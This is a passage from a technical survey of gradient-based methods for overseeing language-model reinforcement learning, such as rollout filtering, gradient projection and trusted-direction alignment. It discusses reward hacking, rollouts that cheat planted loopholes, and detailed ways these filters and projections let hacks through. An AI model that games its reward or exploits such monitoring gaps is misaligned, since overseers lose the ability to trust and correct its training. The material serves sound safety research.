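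The training reward enters the score only through the rollout's own advantage. If one advantage $A_i$ applies to the whole response, the score is

$$g_i \cdot r = A_i \left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \cdot r\right).$$

The term in brackets is positive when making this response more likely would also make the demonstrations more likely. The filter therefore drops rewarded responses when the term is negative and penalized responses when it is positive, because both updates would make the demonstrations less likely. In the earlier group with one cheat and seven honest failures, an ideal version would drop the cheat along with any honest failures that reason like the demonstrations. An overseer would want this result, and getting it requires no description of the cheat. However, the gradients must separate cheating from honest work, which Shu and colleagues did not test.

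With five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO was significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems, 68% of sampled answers were correct with I-PPO, compared with 56% with PPO. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the human solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use during reinforcement learning, rather than from removing harmful rollouts. Random filtering and I-PPO without the weights both did worse than full I-PPO.

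The result most relevant to oversight concerns rollouts that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. These earn the same reward as sound solutions because the reward depends only on the final answer. Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the math rollouts with correct answers for broken logic, nonsensical reasoning and skipped steps. Nonsensical reasoning was rare, and the table gives the shares for the other two.

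| Model | Broken logic: dropped | Broken logic: kept | Skipped steps: dropped | Skipped steps: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho 1B | 9.1% | 3.6% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.5% | 1.8% | 28.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.7% | 0.6% | 25.7% | 13.1% |
| Phi-3 4B | 1.9% | 0.6% | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 0.8% | 27.3% | 11.4% |

For every model, flawed reasoning was about two to three times as common among the dropped rollouts as among the kept ones, so the scores carry information that the reward lacks. But the filter is a weak detector. Most of the correct rollouts it dropped had no flaw that GPT-4o could find, and it kept many flawed ones. At the Llama rates, a filter that kept twice as many correct rollouts as it dropped would still train on 42% of the cases of broken logic. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o disagreed with human raters on 7 of 100 rollouts, which is a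 higher rate than most of the rates of broken logic in the table.

Some of the dropped rollouts suggest that the filter responds partly to style. One question gives a ratio of two cats to three dogs and a total of 14 cats. The policy correctly answered 21 dogs in two short sentences, and the rollout scored −0.0014. In another rollout, the policy calculated a reading speed of −30 pages an hour but still reported the right answer. That rollout scored −0.0008, closer to passing than the sound but brief solution. Shu and colleagues also found that the most common features among the kept rollouts were step-by-step arithmetic and a final line in the requested format. A reference built from worked solutions would favour these features.

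Demonstrations can also shape the reward. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) give a bonus to correct rollouts that resemble an expert's solution to the same problem. They measure resemblance by the cosine between short vectors derived from gradients at the model's output layer, which adds less than 9% to training time. A correct rollout gets a reward of 1, plus half of any amount by which its cosine exceeds the average for correct rollouts. Wrong answers get 0. GRPO did better on competition mathematics with this reward.

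GRPO's normalization can greatly amplify this small bonus. In six problems that Zheng and colleagues examined, correct rollouts had an average cosine of 0.45 if they used the expert's method and 0.13 if they used another valid method. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass, four with each cosine. Their rewards are then 1.08 and 1.00, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of 1 and −1. Without the bonus, the group would have no effect on training. If the four lower-scoring rollouts were hacks, training would now discourage them, but it would also discourage four honest solutions that used an unusual method. And if one hack passes while the other seven rollouts fail, it is the only "correct" rollout, so it still gets the full point and an advantage of 2.65.

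### Ranking problems against trusted answers

GradAlign scores whole training problems by how well their gradients align with the policy gradient on a small trusted set. In each selection round, Yang and colleagues sample 16 answers to each of about 5,000 candidate problems, rank the problems by the cosine similarity between the two gradients, and train on the top quarter.

They tested GradAlign on bad rewards by corrupting half of a mathematics training set. Each answer to a corrupted problem had a 50% chance of earning a reward, regardless of its content. They used 64 answers per problem for scoring and competition problems from 2022 as the trusted set. They compared GradAlign with random selection, a method that prefers problems the model solves about half the time, and LearnAlign, which scores problems by how well their gradients agree with those of other problems in the training set.

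| Selection method | Corrupted share at the start | Corrupted share after 100 steps | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| LearnAlign | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Closest to half solved | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

The difficulty-based method failed badly because rewards on corrupted problems were decided by coin flip, so every corrupted problem looked half solved. By step 100, LearnAlign, which uses no trusted set, was hardly better than chance at avoiding corrupted problems. This supports using an outside reference, although the two gradient methods also differ in other ways.

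GradAlign's filter got worse at excluding corrupted problems as training went on. At the start, it selected about 9% of the corrupted problems and 41% of the clean ones. After 100 steps, it selected 15% and 35%. The filter is still useful for training, but an overseer could not treat a selected problem as safe.

Random rewards are also easier to filter out than hacks. A random reward is unrelated to what the model wrote, so its gradients average out to zero. GradAlign can drop a problem with random rewards simply because it ranks below the top quarter. A hack produces a gradient with a consistent direction, which may well have a positive cosine with the reference if hacking and honest work share skills such as reading code.

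GradAlign also scores different rollouts from the ones it trains on. After choosing the problems, it generates 128 new rollouts for each. Suppose a hack appears in one rollout out of 200. The chance that it appears at least once is about 8% in 16 scoring rollouts, but about 47% in the 128 training rollouts. Because GradAlign only chooses problems, an overseer would need to score the training rollouts as well.

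### Does normalizing advantages change the direction?

GradAlign compares GRPO gradients, and GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation. If this division changed the direction of the reference gradient, the cosines would measure agreement with the wrong objective. The earlier theorem by Yang and colleagues shows that the division preserves this direction on average for a single problem with rewards of 0 or 1. The theorem assumes that the current policy produced the rollouts and that there is no clipping or KL penalty.

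The formula of Bay and Yearick gives a short version of the proof. For $k$ successes in a group of $G$, the update is $\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. Let $p$ be the probability of success. The average log-probability gradient of a successful response is $\nabla p / p$. The average over all responses is zero, so for a failed response it must be $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. For groups with $k$ successes, where $k$ is neither 0 nor $G$, the expected update is therefore

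$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G\,p(1-p)}\,\nabla p.$$

This is a positive multiple of $\nabla p$ for every such $k$, and unanimous groups contribute nothing, so averaging over $k$ changes the length but not the direction.

The theorem covers one problem at a time, but the reference averages over many, and normalization gives them different weights. In large groups, normalization multiplies each problem's true gradient by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time gets about 2.3 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. The reference still points toward better performance on the trusted set, but it gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

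Even the single-problem result fails with more than two reward levels. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible answers, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The policy has one parameter per answer and currently chooses each with equal probability. The gradient of the expected reward is $\frac{1}{9}(-4, -1, 5)$, which makes the second answer slightly less likely because its reward of 1 is below the average of 4/3. In GRPO with groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the two rewards, so the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. The second answer is the better of the two as often as it is the worse, so the expected update is $\frac{1}{9}(-2, 0, 2)$.

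The two directions are only 11 degrees apart, but the gap grows to nearly 30 degrees if the top reward is 100 instead of 3. Even an 11-degree gap can change whether a sign test keeps an update. A candidate update of $(0, 10, 1)$ lowers the expected reward, since its dot product with the true gradient is −5/9. Its dot product with the normalized version is 2/9, so a sign test using that version would keep it.

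This matters whenever the trusted objective gives partial credit or comes from a reward model. A simple remedy is to compute the reference without dividing by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues show that subtracting the group's mean reward scales the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction. The candidate's gradient should stay normalized if training normalizes it, because the overseer wants to know the effect of the actual update.

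### Dot product or cosine

Switching from dot product to cosine can reverse a ranking. Suppose the reference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and there are three rollouts.

| Rollout | Gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| B | (30, −15) | 33.5 | 30 | 0.18 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | 1.1 | −1 | −0.18 |

B has the highest dot product, because a tiny step along B raises the trusted objective most. A has the highest cosine, because it points almost straight along the reference. A sign test keeps A and B and drops C with either score, since dividing by positive lengths cannot change a sign.

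B is the worrying case because its component along the reference has length 6, while its perpendicular component has length 33. Most of what B would teach therefore has no effect on the trusted objective, at least to first order. It could be a harmless change in style or a new way to cheat. The test drops C, but C would have very little effect anyway, because it is B reversed and one-thirtieth as long.

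B's length also makes the first-order prediction less reliable. Suppose the trusted objective curves downward equally in every direction, so that a step $d$ changes it by $r \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2$. With a step size of 0.1, A raises the objective by about 2.3. B lowers it by about 2.6, because the quadratic penalty for its long step exceeds the gain of 3 that the dot product predicts.

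Yang and colleagues compared the two scores in their coin-flip experiment. The cosine separated clean problems from corrupted ones more clearly, and training with it gave higher accuracy, probably because a long gradient can get a large dot product from a small chance overlap with the reference. But the experiment ranked problems to improve performance. For oversight, the cosine has the opposite weakness, because it gives C the same score as a gradient thirty times longer in the same direction.

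An overseer could simply record both scores, together with the length of the perpendicular component. In a real model, that component will usually be the larger one. With a cosine of 0.1, it is about ten times as long as the component along the reference. A rollout with a positive score should therefore help the trusted objective slightly, but the score doesn't measure most of the update.

### How much to drop, and how to weight the rest

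Although a negative score predicts harm, Hu and colleagues found that dropping every record with a negative score was often worse than dropping only some of them. In a simulated lunar landing task, removing the worst eighth of these records reduced the number of training rounds by 28% on average, compared with 9% for removing all of them. In one navigation task, however, removing all of them gave the largest average reduction.

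They attribute this to influence not being additive, meaning that the effect of removing many records together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Out-of-date scores probably contribute too, since each buffer in the control tasks is scored once and then used for 320 minibatch updates.

I-PPO uses zero as the cutoff anyway, and its scores move toward zero during training. In one run, negative scores outnumbered positive ones after about 200 of 382 steps. Shu and colleagues see this as a natural way to stop early, because the policy has little left to learn from its own rollouts. But when most scores are close to zero, their signs may only reflect noise, and an empty buffer would not show that the remaining updates were harmful.

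The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Gong and colleagues found that dropping more data improved performance up to a point and then reduced it. An overseer who fears a rare but serious hack may accept a much larger loss of good data and require a clearly positive score, as GradAlign does in effect by keeping only the top quarter. This stricter threshold also removes updates that are nearly perpendicular to the reference, which a test for negative scores would let through. However, it would also discard a lot of legitimate learning, particularly of skills that the trusted set does not cover. In another case study by Gong and colleagues, a mathematics rollout scored −0.46 simply because the reference represented harmlessness.

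The reference set can contain a few mistakes and still help. When Gong and colleagues replaced one of their eight harmlessness prompts with an unrelated prompt, the trained model's score fell only from 2.92 to 2.83. The score was 2.60 with two replaced and 2.36 with four, slightly below the 2.41 from training on all the data. The replacements were random, though, so the experiment didn't test eight prompts that all miss the same kind of harm.

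Weighting avoids a hard cutoff but can favour the wrong rollouts. I-PPO multiplies each remaining gradient by a weight proportional to its dot product, which already contains the advantage, so a rollout's contribution to the update grows with the square of its advantage. In a GRPO group with one pass and seven failures, the passing rollout's advantage is seven times as large as each failure's. With I-PPO's weights, its contribution would be 49 times as large, other things being equal. If that rollout is a hack that the sign test failed to remove, weighting makes the damage worse. Weighting by the cosine instead would avoid the squaring.

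Filtering and weighting also change what training optimizes. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that if a rollout's reward decides whether it enters the update, selection depends on the learning signal. The policy gradient formula estimates the gradient of expected reward only when it averages over all sampled rollouts. After a filter based on scores, the update follows a different, unstated objective. An overseer may want this when the reward is flawed, but can no longer assume that training will end up where the original objective would have led. The survey also warns that once a developer permanently removes a prompt, nobody will notice if the model later gets worse at it, so the overseer should keep testing the model on whatever the filter removes.

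Dropping or weighting a rollout can't separate its good parts from its bad parts. In the example above, I-PPO's rule drops C and weights A by 0.89 and B by 1.11. Whatever weight B gets, its perpendicular part remains five and a half times as long as its useful part, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number changes only its length.

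## Projecting out the part of an update that conflicts with a trusted objective

Unlike weighting, projection can remove the part of a gradient that conflicts with the trusted objective and keep the rest. Researchers developed the method for training one network on several tasks and proved most of its guarantees for that setting.

### Gradient surgery in multi-task learning

A network that learns several tasks at once usually follows the sum of their gradients. If one task's gradient is much longer than the others, it dominates the sum, and performance on the other tasks may get worse. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argue that conflict between gradients does little damage unless the gradients also differ greatly in length and the objectives curve sharply. Under those conditions, a step improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task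 more, than their gradients predict.

Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), does the following at each training step:

1. Compute every task's gradient and make a working copy of each.
2. Compare one working copy with the other tasks' original gradients, in random order.
3. Whenever the dot product is negative, subtract the working copy's component along that other gradient.
4. Do the same for every task, add up the working copies, and pass the sum to the optimizer.

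PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged, so tasks can still help each other. In multi-task reinforcement learning, it beat earlier approaches by more than 30 percentage points.

For two tasks with convex losses and small enough steps, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the combined loss or a point where the two gradients have exactly opposite directions. At such a point, each projection removes the entire gradient, so training stops even if the combined loss could still fall. They consider this unlikely in practice because noisy gradients almost never have a cosine of exactly −1.

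Another of their theorems gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for one PCGrad step to beat an ordinary step. The curvature and the step size must be large, and the cosine must be no higher than $-2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the gradients' lengths. At a cosine of −0.16, for example, one gradient would have to be over 12 times as long as the other. The theorem therefore applies to large steps and strong conflicts, whereas the first-order argument for screening assumes small steps.

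Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, object that PCGrad can stop at any Pareto-stationary point. At such a point, some weighted average of the task gradients is zero, so no small step improves every task to first order. There are usually many of these points, and the starting parameters determine which one training reaches. One task may therefore end up well trained at another's expense. Their own method, CAGrad, chooses the update $d$ that solves

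$$\max_d \; \min_i \; g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert d - g_0 \rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert,$$

where $g_0$ is the average gradient. Among the updates close to the average, it picks the one that does most for the task that gains least. If $c$ is below 1, CAGrad provably converges to a stationary point of the average objective, and $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent.

The average is the wrong target for an overseer if one of the objectives is an exploitable reward. Liu and colleagues mention that $g_0$ could be the gradient of another objective the user chooses, but leave this to future work. If $g_0$ were the gradient of the trusted objective, the same proof would imply that training converges to a point where that gradient is zero, and the training reward could only affect the path taken.

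An older method comes closer to what an overseer needs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, wanted a network to learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Their method, GEM, stores some examples from each earlier task and computes a gradient $g_k$ on each of these memories. If the new task's gradient $g$ conflicts with any of them, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that conflicts with none:

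$$\min_{\tilde g} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde g \rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every earlier task } k.$$

This is a quadratic program, and its dual form has one variable per earlier task instead of one per parameter, so solving it takes little compute. On 20 tasks of recognizing rotated digits, with one pass through the data, average final accuracy was 86% with GEM and 53% with ordinary training in the same order. Learning later tasks raised accuracy on earlier ones by 5 points on average with GEM and lowered it by 8 without it.

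*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) reduced the computation GEM needs by using one gradient averaged over all the memories, which takes a single dot product and no quadratic program. This protects only the average loss across old tasks, so one old task can get worse while others improve.

### Surgery between domains in language model training

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used PCGrad in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and general chat, where a reward model scores the response. The two domains' gradients often conflicted. The paper compared mixing the domains without PCGrad, applying PCGrad to the whole gradient, and applying it separately within each module of the network, such as one layer's attention block. The table gives average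 scores over all the paper's benchmarks.

| Model and training domains | Plain mixing | Whole-gradient surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, math and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, math and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math, chat and instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

Both kinds of surgery helped, but with two domains the modular version was barely better, and not every domain improved. Llama's mathematics score in the two-domain run was 34.1 with plain mixing, 37.3 with whole-gradient surgery and 33.5 with modular surgery.

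Projecting each module separately also makes sense for oversight, because an update's dot product with a reference is the sum of the modules' dot products. Suppose one module contributes 3 and another −2. The total is 1, so a test on the whole gradient detects no conflict. Modular projection removes the −2 and leaves the total at 3. With a single reference, modular projection never leaves the trusted objective worse off, to first order, than whole-gradient projection. However, it alters more of the training update, and each extra sign test is another place where noise can change the result.

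Cai and colleagues also left some kinds of module out of the surgery. Leaving out the normalization layers sharply lowered both mathematics and chat scores, even though these layers have the fewest parameters. An overseer who applies the projection only to the large weight matrices to save memory could therefore miss important conflicts.

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization* that gradient surgery tends to make updates more variable when applied to noisy gradients from rollouts, and that storing a gradient for every domain can exhaust memory. They instead update on one domain at a time, in random order.

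Li, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *CONGRAD*, use projection only to build a reference gradient for choosing training data. They train models on preferences in ten languages, apply PCGrad to the languages' average gradients, and keep the half of the new training pairs whose gradients best align with the result. After five rounds, the trained Llama model won 73% of comparisons with the original model, versus 67% when it was trained on all the pairs. Keeping the pairs with the largest reward gap did nearly as well, at 71%.

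### Protecting safety training during fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has a problem similar to an overseer's, because a few harmful examples in a customer's data can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) computes a safety gradient from 100 trusted examples. When the customer's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, it projects out the conflicting part of the customer's gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. It then updates the model with the sum of the two.

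SafeGrad was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, some harmful and the rest from a sentiment classification task. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed into the data | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
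| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at about 94%. This is strong evidence that a one-way rule can protect a specific behaviour while the model learns something else.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from projection. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient at 0.02 with harmless data, −0.05 with a quarter of the data harmful, and −0.16 with all of it harmful. At −0.05, projection shortens the customer's gradient by about 0.1%. Either the tiny component it removes would have taught most of the harmful behavior, or adding the safety gradient provided much of the protection. The ablations vary the safety loss, its weight and the number of examples, but not the projection.

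SafeGrad's safety gradient reduces the KL divergence between the original and current models' output probabilities on the safety prompts. This loss worked much better than one that imitates written refusals. With 20% harmful data, the unsafe rate was 4.4% with the KL loss and 11.7% with the imitation loss. With only ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, the rates were 4.6% and 31.5%. The KL loss requires a second copy of the model, and memory use multiplied by time was nearly four times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

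An overseer could use the same loss on any prompts where the model already behaves well, without writing any answers. But the divergence and its gradient are zero before training starts, so the first update passes through unchanged and the protection begins only once the model has drifted. The test also favoured the method, because the harmful training examples and the safety examples came from the same dataset. An overseer worried about an unknown reward hack has no safety examples matched to it in this way.

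Developers also use projection to protect capabilities from safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of general tasks, find the subspace those gradients span, and remove the component of each safety gradient that lies in it. In a two-stage training pipeline, this raised the average gain across safety and general benchmarks from 34% to 43% for a Qwen model, and from 20% to 33% for a Llama model. Unlike GEM, this method removes components that would improve the general tasks as well as those that would harm them.

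*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a related rule to policy gradients for safety. The method collects a layer's inputs on general tasks in a matrix $K$ and projects the layer's gradient $G$ so that $GK = 0$. A plain gradient step then leaves the layer's outputs on those inputs unchanged, whatever the step size. The projection works the same way whichever objective a developer protects, so an overseer judging a claim that training used projection has to know which objective the developer protected.

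### One-sided and symmetric projection

Multi-task gradient surgery gives its objectives equal priority. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other, as does *MCPDisCo* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a defence for customer fine-tuning, randomly chooses whether to correct the customer's gradient or the safety gradient, so that neither objective has priority. An overseer wants the trusted objective to have priority, so only the reinforcement learning gradient should be changed.

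Take a trusted gradient $r = (3, 4)$ and a reinforcement learning gradient $g = (4, -8)$. Their dot product is $12 - 32 = -20$, so they conflict. The squared length of $r$ is 25, and the one-sided projection is

$$g' = g - \frac{-20}{25}\,r = (4, -8) + 0.8\,(3, 4) = (6.4, -4.8).$$

The projected update's dot product with $r$ is $19.2 - 19.2 = 0$, so it no longer conflicts with $r$. Projection shortens the update from about 8.94 to 8, which leaves 89% of its length.

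PCGrad would also remove the trusted gradient's component along $g$, which turns $(3, 4)$ into $(4, 2)$. The table shows the first-order change in each objective per unit of step size.

| Update | Vector | Trusted objective | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | (4, −8) | −20 | 80 |
| Plain sum of both gradients | (7, −4) | 5 | 60 |
| PCGrad | (10.4, −2.8) | 20 | 64 |
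| One-sided projection | (6.4, −4.8) | 0 | 64 |
| One-sided projection plus the trusted gradient | (9.4, −0.8) | 25 | 44 |

PCGrad improves both objectives here, but its gain on the trusted objective is $\lVert r \rVert^2 (1 - \cos^2)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the two original gradients, so the gain shrinks toward zero as the conflict gets worse. If the overseer also trains on the trusted objective, the one-sided rule gives that objective the full gain of 25 at any degree of conflict. Correcting one of the two gradients at random and then adding them would give a gain of 25 on about half of such steps and 0 on the others.

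Exactly opposite gradients stop PCGrad, but they don't stop training under the one-sided rule. The rule reduces the reinforcement learning gradient to zero and keeps the trusted gradient, so training continues in the trusted direction.

A more serious weakness of one-sided projection is that the projected update still improves the training objective by 64 of the original 80 (last column). In general, the share of the improvement that remains is $1 - \cos^2$, which is 80% here and 99% at a cosine of −0.1. If the rollout earned its reward by cheating, the model still learns most of the cheat. Projection only prevents first-order damage to the trusted objective, whereas dropping the rollout, as in the previous section, prevents the model from learning anything from it. A reasonable compromise is to drop rollouts that conflict strongly and project the rest.

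Where possible, the overseer should project each rollout's gradient separately, because one rollout's conflict can disappear in the sum.

### Several references at once

With more than one trusted objective, projecting an update against each in turn can bring back a conflict that an earlier projection removed. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that PCGrad makes only one pass, so with three or more objectives its result may still conflict with some of them.

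The same problem arises with two references, $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 4)$, and one training gradient, $(-2, -1)$. Projecting the gradient against the first reference gives $(0, -1)$, which conflicts with the second. Projecting this result against the second gives $(-0.48, -0.36)$, which conflicts with the first again.

GEM's quadratic program imposes both constraints together, and here it returns the zero vector. No update that satisfies both constraints would raise the training objective, so it is best to skip the step. An overseer with several references should therefore solve the joint problem, which is small, or repeat the projections until no conflict remains.

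### How conflict survives projection

Projection sets the measured dot product to zero, but the true conflict may be almost as large as before because the overseer measures the reference on a limited sample.

*Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this projection for training with a main objective and a less important auxiliary one. The method keeps the main gradient and adds only the part of the auxiliary gradient perpendicular to it. For an overseer, the trusted objective would be the main one. The paper shows that when noise dominates the main gradient, the projected auxiliary gradient is on average $(1 - 1/p)$ times the original, where $p$ is the number of parameters. In a model with a billion parameters, projection would then remove on average about a billionth of the auxiliary gradient.

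Moderate noise is nearly as damaging. Suppose the measured reference is the true one plus random noise that is $k$ times as long. In a large model, the noise is almost perpendicular to both the true reference and the training gradient. Removing the component along the measured reference then removes only a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + k^2}$$

of the true conflict. With noise three times as long as the signal, 90% of the conflict remains. Yi and colleagues plot the cosine after surgery, fixed at zero, as proof that the conflict is gone. The plot confirms only that the code did the subtraction, and the low rate of unsafe answers is much better evidence.

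Hsieh and colleagues project against a moving average of recent gradients of the main objective, which is far less noisy than the gradient from a single batch. This greatly improved their results. Without it, multi-task methods often did no better than adding the objectives together. But in reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so a longer average is less noisy but more out of date.

Curvature can also cause harm. In the earlier model of a trusted objective that curves downward equally in every direction, again with a step size of 0.1, the original update $(4, -8)$ lowers the objective by 2.4, and the projected one still lowers it by 0.32. These decreases can add up over thousands of steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found it useful to push the update slightly past perpendicular, toward helping the earlier tasks. Here, adding 0.9 times the reference instead of 0.8 gives $(6.7, -4.4)$,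 which lowers the objective by only 0.07.

Adam's rescaling can fully restore the conflict when a method passes the projected gradient to the optimizer, as PCGrad does. If past gradients have been four times as large for the first parameter as for the second, Adam turns $(6.4, -4.8)$ into a multiple of $(1.6, -4.8)$, whose dot product with the trusted gradient is −14.4. *MCPDisCo* warns that projection describes only the local geometry and does not guarantee improvement under real optimizer steps. Projecting the step after Adam computes it is better, and also removes harmful momentum from earlier updates.

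### Keeping only trusted directions

All these methods remove a specific part of the update and apply the rest. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* instead uses trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), mentioned earlier, which keeps only the part of the update that lies in directions learned from clean data.

TDGA starts with a small number of supervised training steps on clean data and records the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition then splits the change into simple parts:

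$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $v_i$ picks out a pattern in the layer's input, $u_i$ is the direction in which the layer's output moves in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. TDGA keeps the output directions of the $K$ strongest parts. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient matrix $G$ with

$$G' = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^\top G, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sigma_j},$$

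and discards everything else. The weights favour the directions that mattered most in clean training. For a matrix with 2,048 outputs and $K = 10$, the update can move the output in only 10 of 2,048 independent directions.

The idea came from comparing a clean run with one that learned to hack. For each weight matrix, the researchers measured the similarity between the strongest output direction of the total change after 20 steps and after 80 steps, where 1 means the same direction. In the clean run, similarity averaged about 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix. In the hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and similarity in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1. Using the five strongest directions gave the same pattern. The paper concludes that hacking arises when updates drift away from the model's stable learning path. The comparison shows that hacking and drift occur together,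 but learning the hack could just as well have caused the drift.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 math problems with a loophole planted in the prompt. The training reward gave credit for answers obtained through the loophole, while the "true" reward came from tests without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps by exploiting the loophole. The table gives the true reward.

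| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, $K = 1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, $K = 5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, $K = 10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization, which both steer training toward flatter regions of the objective, only delayed the collapse. With TDGA, the model was still solving about half the problems legitimately after two epochs. This result is the most direct evidence so far that restricting gradients can limit reward hacking in a language model.

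TDGA's gain comes from avoiding the collapse, since its scores after two epochs are close to the peak of ordinary training. A developer with a loophole-free test could get most of the benefit by stopping ordinary training at its peak. TDGA does not need that test during training, but it needs clean data for the supervised steps. If that data also contains the loophole or omits a skill that the tasks require, the trusted directions will be wrong or incomplete.

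TDGA may also delay hacking instead of preventing it. A larger $K$ gives the model more freedom to learn, including to learn the hack. With $K = 1$, the training reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps, but the paper claims this for larger values of $K$ only up to step 200. If the stated batch size counts rollouts, two epochs take about 190 steps, so the two-epoch scores come from just before step 200.

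The researchers call the work preliminary, and it covers one model and one planted loophole. It also lacks an important comparison with projection onto random directions. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, so with $K = 10$ they average 0.1. TDGA therefore shrinks the gradient as well as redirecting it, and some of the delay may come from slower learning in general.

### Removing a direction or keeping a subspace

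PCGrad's rule removes only the one conflicting direction from an update, so a new way to cheat passes through unchanged if it is perpendicular to the trusted gradient. TDGA keeps only the part of an update that lies in a small subspace, so it removes a new way to cheat that lies outside that subspace. This makes TDGA more promising against unanticipated hacks, but it also removes legitimate new skills that lie outside the subspace.

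But a subspace has no sign. In the worked example, let the trusted direction be $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is $(3, 4)$ scaled to length 1, and apply TDGA with $K = 1$. The gradient $(4, -8)$ has a component of −4 along this direction, so TDGA keeps

$$-4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-2.4, -3.2).$$

The dot product of this vector with the trusted gradient is −20, as before. One-sided projection keeps the harmless component $(6.4, -4.8)$ and removes the harmful component $(-2.4, -3.2)$. TDGA does the opposite, because a step backwards along a trusted direction still lies in the trusted subspace.

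TDGA also doesn't constrain the input side, so an update may move the output in a trusted direction in response to any input, including the text that reveals the loophole. Restoring the sign would help with both problems. The sign of a single $u_i$ is arbitrary, since reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, but the whole clean change $\Delta W$ has a definite direction. An overseer could multiply $\Delta W$ entry by entry with each proposed step and add up the results. A negative total means the step undoes some of what the model learned from clean training, and one-sided projection against $\Delta W$ would remove that part.

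Another difficulty is finding the right subspace. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that became broadly misaligned after supervised training on narrow bad advice. Nadaf took the model from before this training, ran the same text through it as the words of a reckless speaker and then of a careful one, and used the differences in activations to find a small subspace for each layer. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

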